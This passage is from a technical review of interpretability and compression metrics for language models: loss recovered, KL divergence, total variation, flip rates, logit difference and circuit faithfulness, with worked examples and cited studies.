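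A small gap makes scores more sensitive to noise. An error of 0.005 nats in the measured loss would change these scores by about nine percentage points, but would change a score with a 10-nat gap by only 0.05 percentage points. The induction experiments limited the noise by pairing each example with the same unrelated text every time.

The same post warns that the percentage can exceed 100% or be negative, and that "it's not actually a fraction". It is negative when the changed model does worse than the baseline. It exceeds 100% when the changed model has a lower loss than the clean one, which can happen if the intervention removes something harmful on that text. Both are possible for loss recovered with any baseline. The developers of causal scrubbing regard the percentage as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. A score of 35% therefore doesn't mean a hypothesis describes 35% of the mechanism,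 and a score of 100% doesn't prove the hypothesis right, because increases and decreases in loss at different positions can cancel.

### Baselines in current use

Zero ablation was still the usual baseline for autoencoders in 2025 and 2026. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used it in *SAEBench*, their benchmark of more than 200 autoencoders. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines loss recovered the same way. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) follows SAEBench and applies the same scaling to KL divergence. Its score is one minus the ratio of the divergence caused by the autoencoder to the divergence caused by zero ablation. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, makes the baseline clear by including "zero-ablation-normalised" in the name of the score.

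Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made the main case for mean ablation in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They argued that the mean keeps the model close to the inputs of the task. Whatever all the inputs share, such as grammar and syntax, remains in the average activation, while the information specific to each input drops out, so the score gives no credit for the shared part. However, they studied only the name prompts in GPT-2 small, and they scaled a drop in logit difference rather than a change in loss on general text. They also used mean ablation only to test whether the reconstructions were necessary for the task. To test sufficiency, they divided by the clean logit difference.

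For loss on general text, mean ablation seems the better baseline for measuring how much information about the input an autoencoder preserves, since a constant output preserves none and should get no credit. Zero ablation has the advantage that many published scores already use it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) don't choose between the two in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, but conclude that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

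Other papers leave the change unscaled. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports increases in loss from splicing, which it calls the splice cost, of 0.080 to 0.238 nats per prediction across nine models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, exactly restoring the direction along which the activations vary most reduced the splice cost by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. With a 10-nat gap, the same improvement would have raised loss recovered from 98.8% to 99.4%, which is easy to overlook.

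### Which scores are comparable

When two interventions act on the same place in the same model, and the researcher uses the same text and baseline for both, loss recovered gives a valid comparison, but the scaling adds nothing because the change in loss ranks them the same way.

Comparing layers is harder because the gap changes with the location. An autoencoder may score higher at one layer only because zeroing that layer does more damage. If the clean and baseline losses are available, multiplying the shortfall from 100% by the gap recovers the change in nats. It is also possible to convert between baselines:

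$$1 - \text{LR}_{\text{mean}} = (1 - \text{LR}_{\text{zero}}) \times \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L(f)}{L_{\text{mean}} - L(f)}$$

In the invented example, the 3% shortfall against zero ablation is a 20% shortfall against mean ablation (3% × 10.0 / 1.5). Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the clean, spliced and zero-ablated losses beside their scores, so readers can calculate the change in nats. Converting the scores to mean ablation would also require the mean-ablated loss.

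Even unscaled changes in loss are hard to compare between models. Splicing raises the loss of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B by almost the same amount, 0.0805 and 0.0804 nats, but their clean losses are 3.96 and 2.88. If both followed the scaling law of the invented example, these increases would be equivalent to training GPT-2 with 45% of its compute and Gemma with 18%, because the same increase is a larger share of Gemma's reducible loss. But each model needs its own scaling law, preferably from the same family of models and the same text. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a nat per token isn't quite the same unit in each.

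To compare papers, a reader has to check the text, the intervention's location, the baseline, and whether the percentage is loss recovered. Mendoza-Smith reports that a compressed autoencoder for Qwen2.5-3B keeps 84% of the loss recovered by a full-sized one, with 293 times fewer learned values in its decoder. That 84% is the compressed autoencoder's loss recovered divided by the full-sized one's. If the full-sized autoencoder recovered 97% of a 10-nat gap, the compressed one would recover about 81% and increase the loss by about 1.9 nats.

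Even in a valid comparison, loss recovered only measures how well the model predicts text. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient for a good autoencoder. Shi and colleagues describe models trained on board games, where one type of autoencoder had higher loss recovered than another but represented the state of the board no better, and sometimes worse.

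## Distance between output distributions, and changed decisions

A distance between the clean and changed outputs can detect changes that leave the loss the same. If $p$ is the clean distribution over tokens at one position and $q$ the changed one, the usual distances are

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

KL divergence is measured in nats. Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Both are averaged over positions. The flip rate is the share of positions at which the top-ranked token changes. If the model always picks the top-ranked token, this is the share of its decisions that change.

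Researchers normally compute all three by running both networks on the same text, which they call teacher forcing. If each network generated its own text, one early difference would give them different contexts from then on, and later comparisons would measure the effect of those contexts as well as the intervention.

Suppose the clean network gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and an intervention changes them to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The KL divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.5) + 0 = 0.102$ nats, the total variation is 0.2, and the top token flips from the first to the second. The other rows show different changes to the same clean distribution.

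| Changed probabilities | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.102 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.161 | 0.20 | no |
| 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.11 | yes |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.05 | no |

The change in the second row has the largest KL divergence but causes no flip, because it only raises the probability of the token that was already ranked first. The change in the third row is much smaller, but it is just enough to reverse the order of the top two tokens, which causes a flip.

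KL divergence is especially sensitive to tokens to which the changed network assigns almost no probability. If an intervention cuts a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% and gives the difference to the only other token, total variation is 0.0099, but the KL divergence is 0.036 nats. It would be infinite if the probability fell to zero. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula gives 0.0095 nats, so a report should state which direction it uses. The usual choice is to weight by the clean probabilities, as in the 0.036 figure.

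### Distance and damage

In the three-token example, the intervention raises the loss by 0.511 nats if the first token comes next, lowers it by 0.511 if the second does, and leaves it unchanged if the third does. If the true frequencies match the clean model's probabilities, the expected change is $(0.5 - 0.3) \times 0.511 = 0.102$ nats, which is the KL divergence. If the true frequencies are 40/40/20, the expected change is zero. If they match the changed model's probabilities, the loss falls by 0.102 nats on average.

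Like the effectiveness scores for single weights, KL divergence therefore equals the expected harm only when the clean model's probabilities are correct. It is most useful when the goal is to preserve behaviour, as in compression or when checking a weight edit for side effects.

Flip counts don't measure harm either. In *Divergent Token Metrics*, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) counted the positions where a compressed model's top choice differs from the original's, and recorded how many tokens came before the first difference. They proved that two models can have almost the same perplexity on a text even if their top choices differ at every position. In the three-token example, this would happen on a text where the third token always came next.

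They also proved that the flip rate on text the clean model generated greedily can't exceed the changed model's average loss on that text divided by 0.69. When the two models' top choices differ, the changed model gives the clean model's choice a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that token is at least 0.69 nats. The loss gives no comparable lower bound on the flip rate, because even the clean model has some loss on its own text, where there are no flips.

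Dutta and colleagues use "flips" to mean only benchmark answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their counts by 20–40% on multiple-choice questions. Their figures are not directly comparable with flip rates over tokens.

### Why flips grow as the square root of KL divergence

When an intervention shifts the logits slightly, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the shifts, so doubling every shift quadruples it.

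Whether a decision flips depends on the margin $g$, the gap between the two highest logits. The intervention changes the gap by some amount $\Delta g$, which only doubles when the shifts double. A flip happens when the gap shrinks by more than $g$, so a shift of size $|\Delta g|$ can flip only the positions whose margin is smaller than that. If $\rho$ is the share of positions per nat of margin near zero, about $\rho|\Delta g|$ of the positions qualify. About half of the shifts widen the gap instead, which leaves

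$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

The flip rate is therefore proportional to the size of the shifts, and the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that size, so the flip rate grows as the square root of the KL divergence. In one test of Gemma-3-4B, Felicio estimated $\rho$ at 0.097 per nat, so an average shift of 0.2 nats would flip about 1% of decisions. Doubling the shifts would flip about 2% and quadruple the KL divergence.

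Total variation grows in proportion to the shifts, like the flip rate. If only two tokens compete, the top one has probability $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and a small change in the gap moves $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)|\Delta g|$ of probability from one to the other. If the margins are spread evenly with density $\rho$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{TV}] \approx \rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g| \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

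This is the same expression as for the flip rate, so in this idealised case there is exactly one flip per unit of total variation. In real models, wide margins are rarer than an even spread implies, which raises the number of flips per unit, but tokens outside the top two also account for some of the total variation, which lowers it. These effects mostly offset each other in Felicio's data.

### How well the conversions hold

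Felicio tested these relationships in October 2026 on 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The changes included several kinds of quantization and pruning, removal of whole layers, and random noise added to the weights. Felicio measured the copies on five sets of text, including school mathematics, general-knowledge questions and Wikipedia articles.

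The median was 1.05 flips per unit of total variation, and 95% of the copies had between 0.89 and 1.29. So for almost any of these models and methods, a total variation of 0.03 means that roughly 3% of decisions changed.

The square-root relation also held closely within a single model and set of text, with fitted exponents near one half. It held for divergences from 0.001 to about 0.25 nats, which covers most models stored with four or more bits per weight. At two bits per weight it no longer held at all, because nearly every decision had already flipped and further divergence could flip few more.

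However, the ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL divergence varied fourfold across models and texts, from 0.13 to 0.57. At a KL divergence of 0.04 nats, these ratios correspond to about 2.6% and 11% of decisions changed. Most of the variation comes from averaging KL divergence over tokens before taking the root. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01 nats, while in another, one token in ten has 0.1 nats and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01 nats. But the flip rate scales with the average of the square roots, which is 0.1 in the first text and 0.032 in the second, so the second has about a third as many flips. On the mathematics problems, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens, a few tokens account for most of the divergence. On Wikipedia text, the divergence is spread more evenly.

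Total variation avoids this problem because it doesn't require taking a root after averaging. Averaging the square root of each token's KL divergence would mostly avoid it too, but reports rarely include that number.

Felicio then compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, to find out how often a distance ranks the wrong copy as closer to its original:

| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL divergence | Wrong order by total variation |
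|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence reliably ranks interventions within one experiment but is less reliable for comparing numbers from different papers. Even within an experiment, it can exaggerate an improvement. Compared with ordinary 4-bit versions, some Gemma models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit weights had 29–57% as much KL divergence from the original, but their flip rate was 55–77% as high.

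In the hardest test, which used code, Felicio registered predictions for eight of the models before measuring anything on a new set of Python problems. Flips per unit of total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, well inside the registered range of 0.76 to 1.29, which was rather wide. Three predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half of the models. In particular, different compression methods no longer gave similar flip rates at the same KL divergence, and one method's flip rate differed by up to 43% from the curve for the others.

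Total variation did less well in a second registered test on three new models. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the median on code was 0.91 flips per unit of total variation, below the registered minimum of 0.99, and Granite-3.3-8B fell just short of the minimum. Predicting a model's flips on one set of text from its total variation on another gave median errors of 10–16%, compared with 34–53% for KL divergence.

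Felicio didn't test ablations of single heads or edits of single facts, so it is unclear whether any of this applies to them. The derivation assumes that shifts widen the top margin about as often as they narrow it, which was true for the compressed models. Ablating a head with a specific job, such as suppressing repeated tokens, may shift the margins mostly in one direction. Anyone who can run both networks can count flips directly, which takes no more compute than calculating a distance.

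### Volume and direction of disagreement

Two interventions can change the same number of decisions but affect performance very differently. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. One scored 33 percentage points lower than the original model on those problems, and the other 5 points higher.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared KL divergence on Wikipedia text with average scores on benchmarks including coding, mathematics and instruction following. It covered 28 published quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions of each model, higher KL divergence went with lower average scores (rank correlation −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations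 were 0.00 and −0.24. Perplexity and the share of unchanged top tokens predicted scores no better among these versions.

To explain this, they sorted the prompts on which the original and the compressed model differ in correctness. If the compressed model gains $\ell$ correct answers and loses $d$ out of $N$ prompts, the volume of disagreement is $v = \ell + d$ and its direction is $f = \ell / v$, the share of differences that are improvements. Then

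$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{v\,(2f - 1)}{N}$$

With 200 prompts and a volume of 20 differences, the score stays the same if 10 of the differences are improvements and falls by two percentage points if only 8 are. Near the baseline, KL divergence had a correlation with volume of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but its correlations with direction were only −0.14 and −0.41, respectively. Over all versions, the correlations with direction were −0.70 and −0.86, because the outputs of badly damaged models mostly change for the worse.

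Lightly compressed models gain about as many right answers as they lose, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less certain of their wrong answers, so compression changes those answers more often. A 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B-chat changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About half of the changed wrong answers became right. About 8% of all answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

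KL divergence may still be useful near the baseline, despite the correlation of zero there. The near-baseline groups have only 17 and 16 models, and the 95% confidence intervals for their correlations run from −0.53 to 0.54 and from −0.63 to 0.33. Nikolić and colleagues also chose the boundary of these groups so that the correlation within them was not significant. They repeated the analysis with all models that kept at least 99% of the original model's score and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23, but selecting on the score also weakens any correlation with it. The Qwen scores in the near-baseline group range only from 0.707 to 0.731, so noise in the benchmarks could hide a real relationship.

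The study also has a conflict of interest. All four researchers list an affiliation with ByteShape, which made 10 of the 28 Qwen versions and 8 of the 41 Devstral versions. In the near-baseline Qwen group, the two ByteShape versions have the highest KL divergence, and one of them has the best score. Leaving both out changes the correlation from about zero to about −0.28, based on the published scores. This is close to the −0.24 for Devstral, whose near-baseline group has no ByteShape versions. With so few versions, neither figure can be distinguished from zero, but together they are compatible with a weak relationship.

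KL divergence has less support as a predictor of success on individual coding prompts. Nikolić and colleagues paired one ByteShape model with each of five others and looked at the prompts that only one of the two solved. The model with the lower KL divergence on a prompt solved it in only 42–49% of these cases. A programmer can write the same function in many ways, so a change in the tokens doesn't necessarily make the code wrong.

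### A scale for KL divergence

The values for familiar changes help in judging whether a given KL divergence is large. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports many of them, measured on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. The results are in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

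| Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 |
| Same model trained with different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Different sizes of the same model | 0.48 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
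| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

The rows for checkpoints, seeds and sizes use Pythia models, while the other rows use various popular models, so comparisons between the two groups are less exact. Even so, the quantization figures look strange, because they imply that storing weights in 8 bits changes a model more than fine-tuning it does, and almost four times as much as retraining it from a different random seed.

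They are also far above the token-level measurements. Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding was 0.0009 nats per token, and Nikolić and colleagues measured 0.0008 and 0.0009 for two 8-bit versions of Devstral. Converting nats per token to bits per byte means dividing by $\ln 2$ and by the average number of bytes per token. The table below assumes four bytes per token, which is typical for English. Assuming three or five bytes would change the ratios by about a quarter.

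| Precision | Felicio (nats per token) | Felicio (bits per byte) | Kishino and colleagues (bits per byte) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.44 | 1,400 |
| 4-bit | 0.108 | 0.039 | 0.49 | 13 |

The units therefore don't explain the gap, but the estimators may explain part of it. Felicio compared the full distributions at each token. Kishino and colleagues used only the log-probability that each model gives to a whole text. For each text, they took the difference between the two models' log-probabilities and subtracted the average difference across texts. They estimated the KL divergence as half the mean square of these centered differences. Since the texts average 972 bytes, 0.44 bits per byte corresponds to a typical centered difference of 24 nats per text, or about 0.1 nats per token.

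For small changes, the two estimators should agree on text sampled from the clean model, because the differences at separate tokens are nearly uncorrelated and their squares add up. But people wrote the texts in the Pile, and a compressed model may be slightly worse throughout some texts and slightly better throughout others. The differences within a text then add up before they are squared. With about 243 tokens per text, this can inflate the estimate by a factor of up to 243. It could easily account for the 4-bit gap, but it would raise Felicio's 8-bit figure only to about 0.08 bits per byte.

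The rest of the 8-bit gap could come from the quantization method. Kishino and colleagues used bitsandbytes, a library whose 8-bit method also rounds most activations, while Felicio's 8-bit figure is for rounding weights alone. Dutta and colleagues found that the bitsandbytes method changed the correctness of 2.5–4.2% of MMLU answers, compared with 0.3–1.4% for GPTQ, which stores only the weights in 8 bits. In the same model, bitsandbytes caused 2 to 13 times as many changes as GPTQ, which by the square-root relation suggests a KL divergence roughly 6 to 160 times as large. Together with the accumulation within texts, this could explain the whole gap.

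It doesn't explain why 8-bit and 4-bit quantization come out almost equal. In the tests by Dutta and colleagues, the 4-bit version of bitsandbytes changed the correctness of 1.7 to 3 times as many answers as the 8-bit version, which would suggest a KL divergence 3 to 9 times as large, not 1.1 times. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization shifted the log-probabilities of the texts in nearly the same pattern for all models of one type, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among Llama-2 models. They interpret this as a structured effect of quantization, but a difference in how they ran the original and quantized models, unrelated to the number of bits, could produce the same pattern. Measuring token-level KL divergence on the same pairs of models would help settle this. Until someone does, the token-level figures seem a better guide to how much quantization changes a model.

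### Numerical precision

KL divergence is hard to compute accurately when an intervention changes almost nothing, because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For clean probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and changed ones (0.501, 0.499), the two terms are about −0.000999 and +0.001001, and their sum is about 0.000002. An error of 0.1% in either term changes the result by about half.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) measured these errors by comparing a small Qwen model with two 8-bit copies, using 16-bit arithmetic. PyTorch's standard function underestimated the average KL divergence by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and returned negative values for 30% and 12% of the tokens. Users often replace negative values with zero, which hides the problem but leaves the errors in the positive values.

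Yang and colleagues recommend computing KL divergence directly from the logits, because more precise arithmetic in the last step isn't enough if the probabilities have already been rounded. Their formula adds only non-negative terms, and in their tests on the Qwen model it gave the correctly rounded answer for every token.

The errors also affect circuit searches, because most connections have tiny effects. With 32-bit arithmetic, 19% of the scores for the name prompts in GPT-2 small and 59% in GPT-2 medium were negative or off by more than 10%. Nearly all of these scores were below about 0.000001 nats, so the 1,000 most important connections stayed the same. With 16-bit arithmetic, the top 1,000 in GPT-2 medium included only 38% of the true top 1,000.

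Low precision can distort flip rates too. The models in Felicio's study normally produced logits in a 16-bit format with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats, so the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of positions. For very small interventions, such ties accounted for most of the flips, so Felicio recomputed the final logits in 32-bit precision for every analysis that depended on the margins.

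## Logit difference, probability, accuracy and rank

KL divergence and total variation cover every token in the vocabulary, including many that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. When an intervention targets one task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", researchers usually look only at how the model scores the correct answer, sometimes compared with a particular wrong one. Five readings are common:

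- **Logit difference:** the logit of the correct answer ("Mary") minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer ("John").
- **Log-probability:** the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
- **Probability:** the softmax probability of the correct answer.
- **Rank:** the correct answer's place in a list of all tokens ordered by logit, with 1 at the top.
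- **Accuracy:** the share of prompts on which the correct answer has rank 1.

The logit difference between two answers equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels in the subtraction. A logit difference of 3 nats means the model gives the correct answer $e^3$, or about 20, times the probability of the wrong one.

The table below uses an invented model with a three-token vocabulary. In the clean run, the logits are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 1 for "the".

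| Change | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 3 | −0.07 | 0.94 | 1 |
| "Mary" loses 2 | 1 | −0.41 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Both names lose 3 | 3 | −0.35 | 0.71 | 1 |
| "the" gains 6 | 3 | −2.13 | 0.12 | 2 |

The changes in the second and third rows have nearly the same effect on probability, but only the change in the second row affects the choice between the names. The change in the third row could come from ablating a head that promotes names in general. The logit difference excludes the effect of such heads, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

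In the last row, the logit difference stays at 3 even though a third answer has overtaken both names. This happens in real models too. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of this kind in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one on essentially every prompt, but produced the correct name on only 69% when any token was allowed. For GPT-2 small, the figures were 99% and 92%.

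Comparing the correct answer with its strongest rival, whatever that is, solves this problem. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses this margin for an image classifier:

$$m(x) = z_{\text{correct}} - \max_{c \neq \text{correct}} z_c$$

The margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest incorrect logit, is positive exactly when the classifier is right. But the intervention may change which incorrect answer has the highest logit, so a change in the margin doesn't always describe the same pair of answers.

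### Saturation

If only two answers are possible, the probability of the correct one is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the logit difference. A fall of 2 in $d$ can therefore have very different effects on probability, accuracy and rank, depending on its starting value.

| Logit difference | Probability | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Top answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
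| 6 to 4 | 0.998 to 0.982 | 0.0155 | 0.016 | no |
| 1 to −1 | 0.731 to 0.269 | 0.46 | 1.00 | yes |
| −4 to −6 | 0.018 to 0.002 | 0.0155 | 1.98 | no |

A component that adds 2 to the logit difference looks 30 times as important in the second row as in the first if its effect is measured by the change in probability. Probability is insensitive near both 0 and 1, while log-probability is insensitive only when the model is confident in the correct answer.

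Heimersheim and Nanda consider logits a more natural unit than probabilities for a transformer. Apart from the effect of a final normalisation step, each component adds some amount to the logit difference. The resulting change in probability depends on what the other components have contributed.

Sharma's results include a clear case of saturation. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on a classifier of aircraft photographs, then blurred the part of each image where a chosen feature was most active. For a feature that responds mainly to the landing gear of Boeing 737s, blurring lowered the margin by 1.40 and the probability of the correct class by 0.002. For a feature that responds mainly to fairings under the wings, it lowered them by 0.67 and 0.051. The first effect is about twice as large as the second by margin but about 25 times smaller by probability, presumably because the classifier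 was more confident about the 737s.

Sharma also set features to zero inside the network. For eight chosen features, this lowered the margin by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.001 for random features. The probability fell by less than 0.001 and no prediction changed, so someone who recorded only probability or accuracy would have concluded that the features had no effect.

Accuracy is worse than probability in this respect, because it changes only when the top answer changes. Suppose a model has a logit difference of −2.5 without five particular heads, and each head adds 1. With all five, the difference is 2.5. Ablating any one head leaves 1.5, so the measured effect of each head on accuracy is zero. If a researcher starts with all five ablated and restores them one after another, only the third has a measured effect, because it raises the difference from −0.5 to 0.5.

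Rank captures some changes that accuracy misses, but it doesn't measure confidence. Moving the top token to second place might take a shift of 0.01 nats or 5 nats, depending on how close the next token is. Rank and log-probability can also give conflicting results for the same intervention, as they did in one experiment on an image model.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare several metrics in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumps when they patch at around layer 15 and barely changes elsewhere. Its probability jumps at around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. A researcher looking for the layer that matters could therefore pick layer 15 or layer 17, depending on the metric.

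### Components that work against the correct answer

Some heads lower the correct answer's score, such as heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small on the name prompts. Removing one of them should raise that score, but the probability can barely rise when the model is already confident in the correct answer. If the logit difference rises from 6 to 8, the probability increases by only 0.002.

The opposite problem occurs when researchers patch clean activations into a run on a corrupted prompt, because probability can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda did this for every head in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the name prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then measured how much each patch changed the probability of "Mary", and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads.

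In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. The threshold for a negative effect was −0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all of that probability to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed when the effect was measured by probability, whereas the logit difference detected both negative heads.

Zhang and Nanda then tried a stronger corruption that replaced all the names with unrelated ones. This lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. The probability metric detected neither head, while the logit difference again detected both.

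### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

The choice of metric also affected an early debate about where language models store facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues argued that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda retested this in 2023 with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted the subject of a prompt, then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a single token position. For each set of layers and each position, they measured how far the model recovered the correct answer.

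One measure is the sum of the effects over layers at the last subject token, divided by the same sum at the middle subject tokens. A high ratio supports the claim that the last subject token is special.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject in its place | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly mattered more under both corruptions when measured by probability, but when measured by logit difference it mattered only slightly more under one and less under the other.

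Saturation is a plausible explanation. If a corrupted run has a logit difference of −5, a patch that adds 2 raises the probability by 0.04 and one that adds 4 raises it by 0.26. The second patch is twice as strong by logit difference but more than six times as strong by probability, so probability exaggerates the peaks. The experiment shows that a peak in probability can be much less pronounced in logit difference, but it doesn't settle where facts are stored.

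Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, because this adds almost no computation once the model has run. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. They consider accuracy better for checking a finished hypothesis than for a search, since researchers often ultimately want to know whether the model gets the answer right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still describes the logit difference as the generally recommended choice. This seems right for finding components that help choose between two known answers. The logit difference is a weaker choice when the task has many plausible answers, and at least the margin or the log-probability should then accompany it.

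### Normalised logit difference and faithfulness

A logit difference of 2 is hard to interpret without the values before and after corruption, so Zhang and Nanda divide by the gap between them:

$$\text{normalised logit difference} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This score has the same form as loss recovered, with the corrupted run as the baseline, so a score of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean result.

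A patch can get a good score by breaking the model. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, where the model prefers the other name. If a patch destroys the model's ability to tell the names apart, the difference becomes 0 and the normalised score is 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately as well. In this example, the wrong answer would become less likely, but the correct one might not become more likely.

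The same ratio can measure the faithfulness of a circuit, which is how closely the circuit run alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. To run a circuit $C$ alone, researchers keep its components and connections and overwrite the signals from the rest of the network, usually with activations from a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. If $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which they overwrite everything, then

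$$F(C) = \frac{\text{LD}(C) - \text{LD}(\varnothing)}{\text{LD}(f) - \text{LD}(\varnothing)}$$

Definitions vary. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the full model's score and the circuit's instead of a ratio. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) computes the ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios, which can give a different result from dividing the average scores.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

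Like loss recovered, faithfulness can exceed 1 or be negative. Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0, helpful heads add 5 in total, opposing heads subtract 2, and the effects are additive. The full model then has a logit difference of 3.

| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All helpful, no opposing | 5 | 1.67 |
| Three-fifths of the helpful effect, no opposing | 3 | 1.00 |
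| No helpful, all opposing | −2 | −0.67 |

The first circuit scores above 1 because it lacks the heads that reduce the full model's performance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports negative scores instead of setting them to zero, because the sign is informative.

The second row is the most misleading because the score is perfect even though the circuit lacks two-fifths of the helpful effect and every opposing head. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

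Extreme scores can also come from the denominator. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about marketing and measured the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others.

| Full model | Corrupted question | Circuit | Faithfulness | Bounded score |
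|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the gap between the full model and the corrupted run is only 0.12, so a modest improvement gives a score of 2.15. In the second row, the model does better on the corrupted question than on the original, so the denominator is negative and the circuit scores above 1 even though it does worse than the full model.

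The last column shows Wu and Barez's alternative, $1 - \min(|1 - F|, 1)$. It treats deviations above and below the full model equally and always lies between 0 and 1. But it uses the same denominator, so a small gap still distorts it. The first circuit differs from the model by 0.14 and the third by 1.09, but both score zero. Printing the three original values beside the score avoids this ambiguity.

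### Faithfulness over circuit sizes

A larger circuit can reproduce more of the model's behaviour, so a single faithfulness score depends on how many connections the researcher allowed. Mueller and colleagues remove this choice by testing each search method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. They plot faithfulness against the share of connections $k$ and calculate two areas:

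$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - F(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

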